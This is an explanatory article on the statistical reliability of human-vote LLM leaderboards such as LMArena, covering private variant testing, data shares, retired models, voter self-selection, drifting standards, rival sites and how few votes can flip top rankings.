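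Singh and colleagues reported two much larger figures. They gave a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary of their results, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The same simulation can't have produced both, because the best of 20 variants should on average beat the best of ten. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires 65. Both are several times the error that would remain after a few thousand votes. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the result depended on that choice and not on anything measured on Arena. LMArena's figure is the better estimate of how much a company gains from luck alone.

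LMArena called a gain of this size minimal, and it is minimal as a difference in quality. But 11 points also separated third place from tenth in the table for late November 2026, so a company that advertises its rank could benefit considerably from the same small amount of luck.

### Identical copies on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena that they were the same model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

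LMArena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, which means two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But four models still ranked between the two copies, and a company free to choose would have published the higher score.

The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If voters had liked the two versions equally, a 38-point gap would have come up only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one. But the paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, so the usual gap may have been smaller.

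The gain from a lucky private test shrinks as new votes arrive. If a company chooses a variant after 3,000 votes and the variant collects another 3,000 after its release, the new votes are as likely to understate its strength as to overstate it, so an initial gain of 11 points falls to about 5.5. After 27,000 new votes, the gain is about 1 point. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that luck in private tests gives no advantage if the public ranking counts only votes cast after the release. But Arena's rules allow a model to enter the leaderboard with votes from its private test, so the gain is largest at launch, when developers announce their scores. Arena could leave those votes out. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

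A company can also benefit without private testing by releasing several near-identical models. Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated votes from them. They added one to five copies of a model and recorded the best rank any copy reached. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had about 30 votes or fewer.

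As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models before the site calculates the scores. No model could then score higher than one its maker had ranked above it. Suppose a company ranks copy A above copy B, and they score 1500 and 1517. The site would lower B's score to 1500, so the company would gain from B's luck only if it had guessed in advance which copy would be lucky. But an unlucky score for a company's best model could also lower the score of a cheaper or more open model that might have led its own category, which would give companies a reason to rank their models dishonestly. To avoid this, Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each category.

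### Variants that voters really prefer

The variants a company tests usually differ in their true scores, so the highest measured score reflects both luck and a real preference among voters. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of N variants scores on average c(N) times this amount above the family's mean. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck.

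If a company tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score is measured with a standard error of 9 points, the best measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant. About 28 of those points are real, and the other 6 are luck that would disappear with fresh votes. The company can therefore gain much more by choosing between different variants than by choosing between identical copies whose scores differ only by luck.

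Voters seem to have really preferred the experimental version of Maverick, and little of its high score can have been luck. When LMArena released its ranking code, the sample results still placed that version close to the leading models, with a margin of error of only 8 points.

*Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same distinction between luck and real differences, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the company releases the variant that voters preferred, its score accurately reflects their preference, but it doesn't show that the company builds better models in general. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models in which the weaker family won because its maker could choose among several variants, while the stronger family had only one entry. The leaderboard could rank the two released models correctly and still mislead a reader who used it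 to compare the companies.

Private tests on Arena also reflect the preferences of the people who happen to vote there. If a company is choosing between a variant that is good at tax questions and one that has a pleasant manner, the test will favour whichever those voters prefer. New votes from the same population would confirm the choice.

Arena requires at least one model in every battle to be public, so companies can't compare their private variants directly. They have to compare each variant's results against other models, which works less well when the variants are similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. They attribute this to voters deciding on the few details that differ between the versions. A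 company that relies on the scores would therefore underestimate how strongly voters prefer one version to another. Correcting for the effect hardly changes the overall leaderboard order.

### Who receives the data

A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives on Arena. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of all battles to estimate its share of the data. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The remaining 61.4% went to proprietary models.

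LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The two groups of open models in the published paper add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute was mostly about which models to call open.

The shares of data also look less unequal per model than per company, because OpenAI and Google had many models on the site. If the other 119 of the 243 models were proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source model.

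Private variants increase a company's share of Arena prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Arena's choice of models also affects this share. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These peaks overstate the usual differences. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample of their own battles.

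LMArena did not deny that it showed some models more often. It said it favoured the best models, whoever made them, because this gave visitors a better experience. Arena's formula reweights the votes so that frequent appearances do not raise a model's score, but those appearances do narrow the score's margin of error and give the model's maker more prompts. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to choose the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain, as Chiang and colleagues had proposed in the site's founding paper. The facts are largely agreed, but it remains in question whether it is fair for a site that runs on volunteers' votes to give its most successful companies the most data.

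### The training experiment

Singh and colleagues then tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training was identical except that data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

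They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They also gave the three versions MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
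|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112% relative gain. The MMLU score fell slightly but not steadily. The researchers took this as a sign that the gain on Arena did not carry over to general ability.

LMArena replied that the experiment had no human voters and was not reliable evidence about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models had a reported correlation of 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on data chosen to resemble the test. GPT-4o may have rewarded a habit that the new training produced and human voters would have liked less. LMArena is right that the 112% can't be read as a gain on Arena.

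The experiment also can't show that Arena's data raised the win rate more than ordinary conversations from another chatbot would have. The model trained without Arena's data was trained on Cohere's collection instead. A fourth version trained on conversations from another chatbot would have helped to settle this. MMLU is a poor check on this, since a model could become much better at conversation without improving on a multiple-choice exam.

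Some separate evidence suggests that old Arena prompts help to predict new ones. About 20% of the prompts sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025 were exact or near duplicates of others, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. Most prompts are still new each month, so a developer would probably learn more from the general mix of topics and the kinds of answers that win than from memorising individual prompts.

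Arena does not object to developers using its data in this way, and its policy is to share conversations from private tests with companies to help them improve their models. The Decoder quotes Arena's team as saying that if this helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Critics and defenders disagree about whether a higher score earned this way is progress. Training on Arena's prompts should make a model more useful to buyers whose staff would ask similar questions, but for other buyers the score may rise without any benefit.

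### Models that disappear from battles

Arena can't keep every old model in use. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. The large number of unannounced removals is more serious than the modest difference between these groups. In its reply, LMArena did not contest the number and promised to mark retired models clearly.

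Removing a model makes the Bradley–Terry fit less reliable because the model's old results stay in the calculation but reflect only the prompts people submitted while it was active. The mix of prompts changes over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

In one simulation, Singh and colleagues ran 2,000 battles among four models while the mix of tasks shifted. When they removed model D halfway through, the final order changed, with A and D ranked too low and B and C too high. B beats D 90% of the time on one task and 20% of the time on another. If the two tasks came up equally often, B would win 55% of their battles, a lead of 35 rating points. If D left while nearly all the battles were on the first task, the record would show B winning almost 90%, a lead of about 380 points.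 B would keep credit for wins it could not repeat on the newer prompts.

Arena's reweighting can give more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared, but it can't correct for a model that no longer appears, because that model has no votes on current prompts to weight.

Removals could also break the chain of shared opponents that connects old and new models. If the models split into two groups and no model in one has faced a model in the other, their scores cannot be used to compare the groups. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues restricted which of seven models could face each other, and the resulting ranking put four of them in the wrong order. They did not show that Arena's real record had split in this way. Both simulations use invented models, so they show how removals can distort a ranking but not how much removals have distorted Arena's. Comparisons between a model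 retired long ago and a new one are most at risk. Comparisons between two current models that still face the same opponents should be much less affected.

### Arena's rules since the dispute

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five recommendations, which Arena had partly carried out by the autumn of 2025. In a policy published on 8 September, LMArena (2025) stated for the first time that all developers may test several variants, and pointed to a public list of retired models. Ten days later, it began marking a leaderboard score as "preliminary" if the model had been in an anonymous test and had not yet received enough new votes. LMArena had originally promised this mark only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and had said it would remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every model from an anonymous test but does not specify how many new votes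 are enough.

Later versions of Arena's policy addressed the problem that Maverick had exposed. Under the 30 April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company can have a model's score published before the model is generally available. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and it has two weeks to release the model. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the released version.

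Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions. It drops an earlier provision that let developers choose a system prompt (hidden instructions that shape a model's behaviour) for the Arena version of a public model. The table compares the rules with the five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Rule in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
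| Publish the score of every variant permanently | Arena shares test results privately and publishes a score only if the company releases the model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No stated limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule; Arena reserves the right to retire models |
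| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience |
| List all removed models | Arena keeps a public list |

The equal chances are a real change, since in September 2025 a public model still appeared more often the higher and less certain its score was. But Arena only guarantees that 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. In those battles, visitors are helping a company develop a product, and they may never learn which one.

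Arena has not adopted the two recommendations that would most restrict selection. A company can still test 27 variants, withdraw 26 and publish the score of the one it releases. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" label that the score may change, but not how many variants the company tried.

Publishing every score would stop companies from choosing which ones to show, but it would also expose unfinished models, and some developers might stop testing on Arena as a result. Yang and Chen suggest the less drastic approach of asking each company for the number of variants it tested and a record showing that it settled the list of variants before seeing any results. The leaderboard could then publish how many variants a company could test before a lead of that size might be due to luck. The record matters because their calculation covers only a choice among existing variants, and not a company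 that looks at the first results, trains new variants to do better and tests again.

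## Who votes, and how voters' standards change

Arena chooses which models enter a battle but not who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, but they reported no survey to support this. By January 2024, they had collected votes from about 90,000 users, who cast 2.7 each on average. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. Voting spiked when the site added new models or updated its leaderboard, which suggests that many voters followed AI news.

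Chiang and colleagues also cited the range of topics as evidence that the prompts reflected real use. Their software sorted the prompts into 600 clusters on subjects from poetry to medicine, and the largest cluster held only about 1% of them. But the same programmer can ask for a poem one day and medical advice the next, so the range of topics doesn't show that the users were diverse.

The audience has since grown much larger. In January 2026 LMArena claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, who held over 60 million conversations a month. Felicis, one of its investors, reported over 4 million model comparisons a month. If the two figures cover the same activity, about one conversation in fifteen produced a comparison. By October 2026 Arena claimed tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays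 a TechCrunch report. A larger audience is probably more varied, but the voters select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by voting.

Arena's public log of August 2024 contains the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the number of exchanges, the lengths of the prompt and answers, several labels for the type of prompt, and a scrambled identifier for each voter. It has no field for the voter's age, country, occupation, education or experience with AI, though Arena may know more about its users than it has published.

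Some smaller sites have asked voters about themselves. *Danoliteracy* researchers invited volunteers, mostly through channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals, to compare 18 models in Danish and, if they wished, give personal details. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the answers suggested a bias towards young men who work in AI. Arena's voters may be more varied, since it doesn't depend on one country's AI newsletters. *compar:IA* (2026), from a French team, lists self-selection among the known limitations of its leaderboard and advises readers to treat the rankings as indicative.

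Some evidence also suggests that Arena's voters judge much as trained people do. For *VisionArena* (2024), which covers battles about images, four PhD students judged a sample of 516 responses. The ranking from their votes correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes. On 100 battles that three of the students judged, users agreed with them 72% of the time when ties were left out, while the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. But PhD students probably resemble the researchers whom Chiang and colleagues expected on the site, so these results are little evidence of how nurses or pensioners would vote.

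### How self-selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose enthusiasts prefer model A to model B by 60% to 40%, while other users prefer B by 70% to 30%. If enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes, A's share is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

If enthusiasts cast 20% of the votes, A's share is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

On Arena's scale, A goes from 28 points ahead of B to 100 points behind, although neither the models nor any voter's preferences have changed. The two models tie when enthusiasts cast two-thirds of the votes.

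With 10,000 votes from the first mix of people, A's 28-point lead would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The leaderboard would show a clear win for A even if enthusiasts made up only 20% of the public and most people preferred B.

Pollsters deal with this problem by weighting each vote by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. In a sample of 1,000 votes, 800 come from enthusiasts, who cast 480 for A, and 200 come from other users, who cast 60 for A. If enthusiasts are 20% of the population, each of their votes gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each of the others gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. A then has 480 × 0.25 + 60 × 4 = 360 weighted votes out of 1,000, which is the correct 36%. However, the 200 votes from other users now make up 80% of the total weight, so the result is only about as precise as one from 300 votes in a properly drawn sample.

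Reweighting requires knowing each voter's group and each group's share of the population, but Arena's log doesn't identify the groups. A 54% share for A could come from the split above, in which case the correct result is 36%, or from a public in which every group prefers A by 54 to 46, in which case 54% is correct. The two logs would look the same. Arena could reweight by language or topic, which it records, but that wouldn't separate enthusiasts from other people who write in the same language about the same things. Even a complete record of traits wouldn't be enough if the ordinary users who visit Arena have different tastes from those who never do.

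### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Even a stable group of voters could make a leaderboard less valid if its standards changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu tested whether Arena's voters became harsher towards models that stayed the same. They kept only "frozen" models, meaning dated versions such as gpt-4-0314 and open models with fixed weights. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, whose underlying model could change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

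They measured how often voters pressed the button for "both are bad". In their account, a voter has a threshold of acceptable quality and presses this button when even the better answer falls below it. They fitted the equation

chance of a "both are bad" vote = α + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own α, its usual rate of such votes. The trend β therefore depends only on how votes on the same two models change over time, not on which models the site shows.

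The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The average rate was 17.1%. A simpler comparison used the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Most of these votes (92%) are from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that lasted only 2.1 months, so the estimate joins many short records. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rate rose by 1.10 points a month. In a month-by-month version of the calculation, the rate was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. The paper's annualised figure of about 21 points is therefore probably too high for the period as a whole.

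The average rating of models on the site rose by 245 points over the same months, but the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards had risen about as fast as the models improved.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu considered whether harder prompts, changes to the models' settings or changes to the website could explain the trend:

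| Votes or adjustment used | Rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Trend between changes to the battle page | 1.03 |
| Final week left out, when traffic jumped | 1.56 |

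Stable answer length is a rough sign that nobody had altered a model's hidden instructions or length limit. The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation because the log doesn't include their text. The researchers calculated that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be between 2.7 and 36 times as important as the measured ones to cancel the trend, depending on how well a complete description of the prompts could predict votes. But the measured features explained only about 2% of the variation, so these multiples are weaker evidence than they seem.

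### Whether individual voters became stricter

The rise in "both are bad" votes could have come from more demanding visitors replacing easygoing ones. To check, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared votes cast by the same person at least a month apart, for 24,508 voters. The rate of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. It rose by 2.30 points a month when they compared only the same person's votes on the same pair of models, though this estimate is less precise because it uses only 11,642 votes.

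New voters also became stricter over time. Their first recorded vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier votes on Arena, so they had probably formed their expectations elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that voters' standards change slowly.

The log identifies voters by network address, however, and an address may not correspond to one person. If several colleagues share an office connection and a stricter one votes later, the log appears to show a single voter becoming stricter. A regular visitor on a new connection looks like a newcomer. These errors weaken the evidence about individuals but not the main trend, which comes from comparing votes on the same models without using the addresses.

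The data also can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading, because a voter who notices more errors will reject more answers even if their standards haven't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker models and then rate the same saved answers.

### Which scores drift

The order of the models was much more stable. In pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points, the higher-rated model won 66.7% of decisive votes overall. From January to August 2024, the estimated trend in its share was 0.00 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the whole change. The rate of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by about 14 percentage points over the same period.

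The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it fell as far as 9.4 percentage points below its starting level before settling 4 to 6 points below it. When the share is about two-thirds, a fall of 5 percentage points cuts the model's lead by about 40 Arena points. Few people voted in those months and the site had few models, so the drop may not reflect a real change in taste. A share pooled across pairs of models can also hide pairs that moved in opposite directions.

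The drift undermines any score based on whether voters consider an answer good enough. Developers who tracked how often voters rejected their models would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged frozen models had become worse. Training data can have the same problem if it combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years. Arena ranks models by which answers voters prefer, so the order of models that compete in the same period is much less vulnerable to the drift.

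The size of a lead may still change depending on how a site counts the votes. In the study's own ratings, a "both are bad" vote gives each model half a win. With the average mix of votes, a model that wins two-thirds of its decisive votes would lead by about 75 points. If another 14% of all votes changed from decisive to "both are bad", its lead would shrink to about 58 points, but the order would stay the same.

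Frozen models can also be used to correct scores that drift. For each of the 18 models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured the monthly changes on frozen pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted them from the results for the model's own pairs. If voters rejected both answers in 20% of a model's battles one month and 27% in a later month, while the rate on the other pairs rose by 6 points, the corrected rise would be 1 point. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

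This correction removes any change the models share, including any caused by harder prompts. It requires a site to keep some old models in its battles, which conflicts with Arena's practice of retiring them. The researchers recommend publishing both the corrected and the current figures, because people's needs may really have grown and a measure of satisfaction should reflect that.

### SEAL Showdown and HUMAINE

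Scale AI and Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, have each built a voting site where the company knows who the judges are. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) presents Scale AI's site as an alternative to leaderboards that rely on hobbyists. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a paper by three Prolific staff members (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), describes Prolific's site.

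| | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Verified users from Scale's network of contributors, in over 100 countries | 23,404 people in the UK and US |
| Sampling | Contributors who use Scale's chat app and agree to vote | Quotas for 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics within each country |
| Pay for voting | None, but free use of the models | £9 an hour |
| Conversation | The user's own, with occasional requests to compare two answers | At least three exchanges on a topic the participant chooses |
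| Recorded traits | Age, country, language, education, profession | Age, country, ethnicity, politics |
| Models | 13 at launch | 28 |
| Access to votes | Scale keeps the votes behind the ranking private | Public dataset |

Gu told Bloomberg that voting was "voluntary and unpaid" and that contributors saw access to the models as a perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). The voters were an unusual group, although her launch post calls the rankings representative. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age was 31, only 7.4% were 55 or older, and 88.6% had a university background. Contributors to a data-labelling company may also have more practice than most people at judging a chatbot's answers.

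Scale AI argues that Showdown's voters are casual users because about 60% of them took part in three battles or fewer. This is weak evidence, since the app decides when to offer a comparison, and a keen user may receive few offers. One advantage of the low counts is that heavy voters have little influence, since people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of Showdown's votes. In Arena's log, by contrast, the busiest 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on frozen pairs.

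Gu reported that the leading model varied by continent and age. ChatGPT led alone in Europe and among users aged 30 to 50. Claude tied with it on the other continents and among users under 30 and over 50, and Gemini also tied for first in Africa, in Oceania and among users over 50. Some of these ties may be due to too few votes. Africa supplied 8.6% of users and Oceania 2.1%, and small groups have wide confidence intervals. Scale ranks one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap.

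The evidence on professions is firmer. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 108,176 battle prompts and took each user's profession from their résumé. They modelled the votes with and without profession and compared the fits using a likelihood-ratio test. The statistic was 393. If profession made no difference, it would average 209 and rarely exceed 250. It was still 305 after they controlled for the topic of the prompt, so differences in what professions ask about don't fully explain the effect. Software engineers judging coding answers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did. The test establishes that professions differ, but with so many battles it would detect even a small difference.

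Petrova and colleagues could reweight their results because they had chosen the groups in advance. They added a term for ties to the Bradley–Terry model and estimated how much each group's view of a model differed from the average. The population score is

θ_pop = θ + (w_age · u_age + w_eth · u_eth + w_pol · u_pol) / √3

Here θ is the model's basic strength. Each u lists the adjustments for the groups on one trait, each w lists those groups' shares of the population, and the dot means multiplying each adjustment by its share and adding the results. Suppose a model's adjustments are +0.3 among the young, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among the old, who make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The age term is then 0.09 − 0.12, or −0.03, which lowers the model's score slightly because the old outnumber the young, who favor it. The paper describes the weights as census data, but neither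 country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

Rankings varied more with voters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so chance must account for some of this movement. But the groups were similar in size, with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons each, so chance alone would have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age.

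HUMAINE also contains a real case of the reversal in the example above. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and first among older people in both countries. A site with mostly young American voters could have ranked Magistral first.

The two companies' rankings also differed, though not necessarily because of their voters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on HUMAINE but fourth on Showdown's September 2025 table. That table used style control, which HUMAINE does not. Without style control, the model would have been first on Showdown too.

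Like Surge AI, Prolific and Scale stand to gain commercially from doubts about unpaid voters. Sacra's investment research report *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* lists both among the companies it covers in the market for human data. Prolific sells access to the kind of participant that its paper recommends. It has released its votes, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) has already reanalysed them, so outsiders can check its claims. Scale promises not to share the votes behind its ranking, or similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train for the leaderboard, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the results and leaves Scale free to sell similar data once it is 60 days old.

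Knowing who the judges are doesn't remove self-selection, because people still choose to join Scale's network or Prolific's panel. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not stratify by gender, education or social class. If people who sign up for paid online studies are more comfortable with chatbots than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, HUMAINE's weights won't correct for that difference.

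## Vote manipulation and rankings that rest on a few votes

A handful of votes can decide which model comes first on a voting site, even if every visitor votes honestly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Removing two of those votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

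### How two votes changed first place

There are far too many possible sets of votes to test each one, so the researchers, from MIT and IBM, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and calculated how the gap would change if a given vote counted slightly less. Surprising results affect the gap most. For example, if a model loses to a weak opponent that the fit gave it a 95% chance of beating, its score drops more than it would after losing an even match.

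They then removed the votes with the largest estimated influence and refitted the scores. The refit confirms each reversal they report. But the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a ranking that passes the test may still depend on a few votes.

In both of the decisive votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. That isn't strong evidence that the visitors were wrong, because GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as GPT-4 and was given GPT-4's answer first in both cases. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study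 warns* that the visitors may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other voting sites, on votes cast by AI judges, and on sports results:

| Data | Total votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share of total | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
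| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 40 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | – |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

In the last column, models tie for first if their confidence intervals allow it, and the ranking counts as changed when a model joins or leaves the tied group. The main Arena ranking was harder to change under this rule, but changing it still took only 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total.

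MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. It has 80 carefully written questions with follow-ups, and its 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the expert judges explain its robustness. But MT-bench was also robust with AI judges, so the human experts can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

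MT-bench's small number of models also affects the percentages. The average model takes part in a third of the votes in MT-bench, but only about 3% in the Arena data. As a share of the average model's own votes, the removed votes come to about 8% for MT-bench and 0.1% for Arena. MT-bench is still far more robust, but by less than the percentages in the table suggest.

### Near-ties and large gaps

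Two votes can close only a very small gap. Suppose a model wins 1,400 of 2,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, which puts it 147 points above them. Removing two of its losses raises the lead by about 0.6 points. The margin of error at 2,000 votes is about 15 points, so the interval already shows that a 0.6-point difference is not meaningful. Gaining 100 points on a rival this way would require removing about 260 of the model's 600 losses.

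The rest of the Arena results fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to change the leader after taking the second-placed model out of the data, and 63 votes after taking out the second to fifth models. Lower in the table, where many models have similar scores, a single vote could change which models made the top ten or the top twenty.

The votes also have to be chosen for their influence. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Arena votes (about 575), the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader kept its place in all 100 trials. The Decoder quotes Broderick as saying that if first place depends on two or three votes, "one can’t assume" that the leader will consistently outperform the other models. That is true of the two GPT-4 versions, but the study gives no reason to doubt that either was better than a model hundreds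 of points below.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test on the same Arena data and also tried reversing and adding votes. They changed which model ranked first by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Reversing takes fewer votes because each reversal takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Huang and colleagues had changed first place with fewer removals, two instead of five on the same data and 18 instead of 179 on WebDev Arena. These numbers therefore depend on how researchers search and treat the data, and fewer votes than either team found might be enough.

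### Careless votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used the same Arena votes to study the effect of visitors who don't take voting seriously. They assumed the recorded votes were correct, replaced some with random ones, and tracked the rankings of three open models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

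Random votes shrink every lead but don't favour any model. A model that wins 60% of its decisive votes would win 59% if a tenth of them were random, which would cut its lead from 70 points to 63. Models with similar scores change places mainly by chance, which would explain why one model rose and another fell. Zhao and colleagues give only one rank per model at each error rate, so another set of random votes might have produced different rank changes.

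Adversarial votes do more damage because they all favor the same model. In a second simulation, 10% of the votes came from an adversary who always voted for a chosen model. Each of the three models promoted this way rose at least four places.

Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless, and such votes are hard to recognise. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and no time limit, but their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a site discarded every vote that others disagreed with, it would lose many sincere ones.

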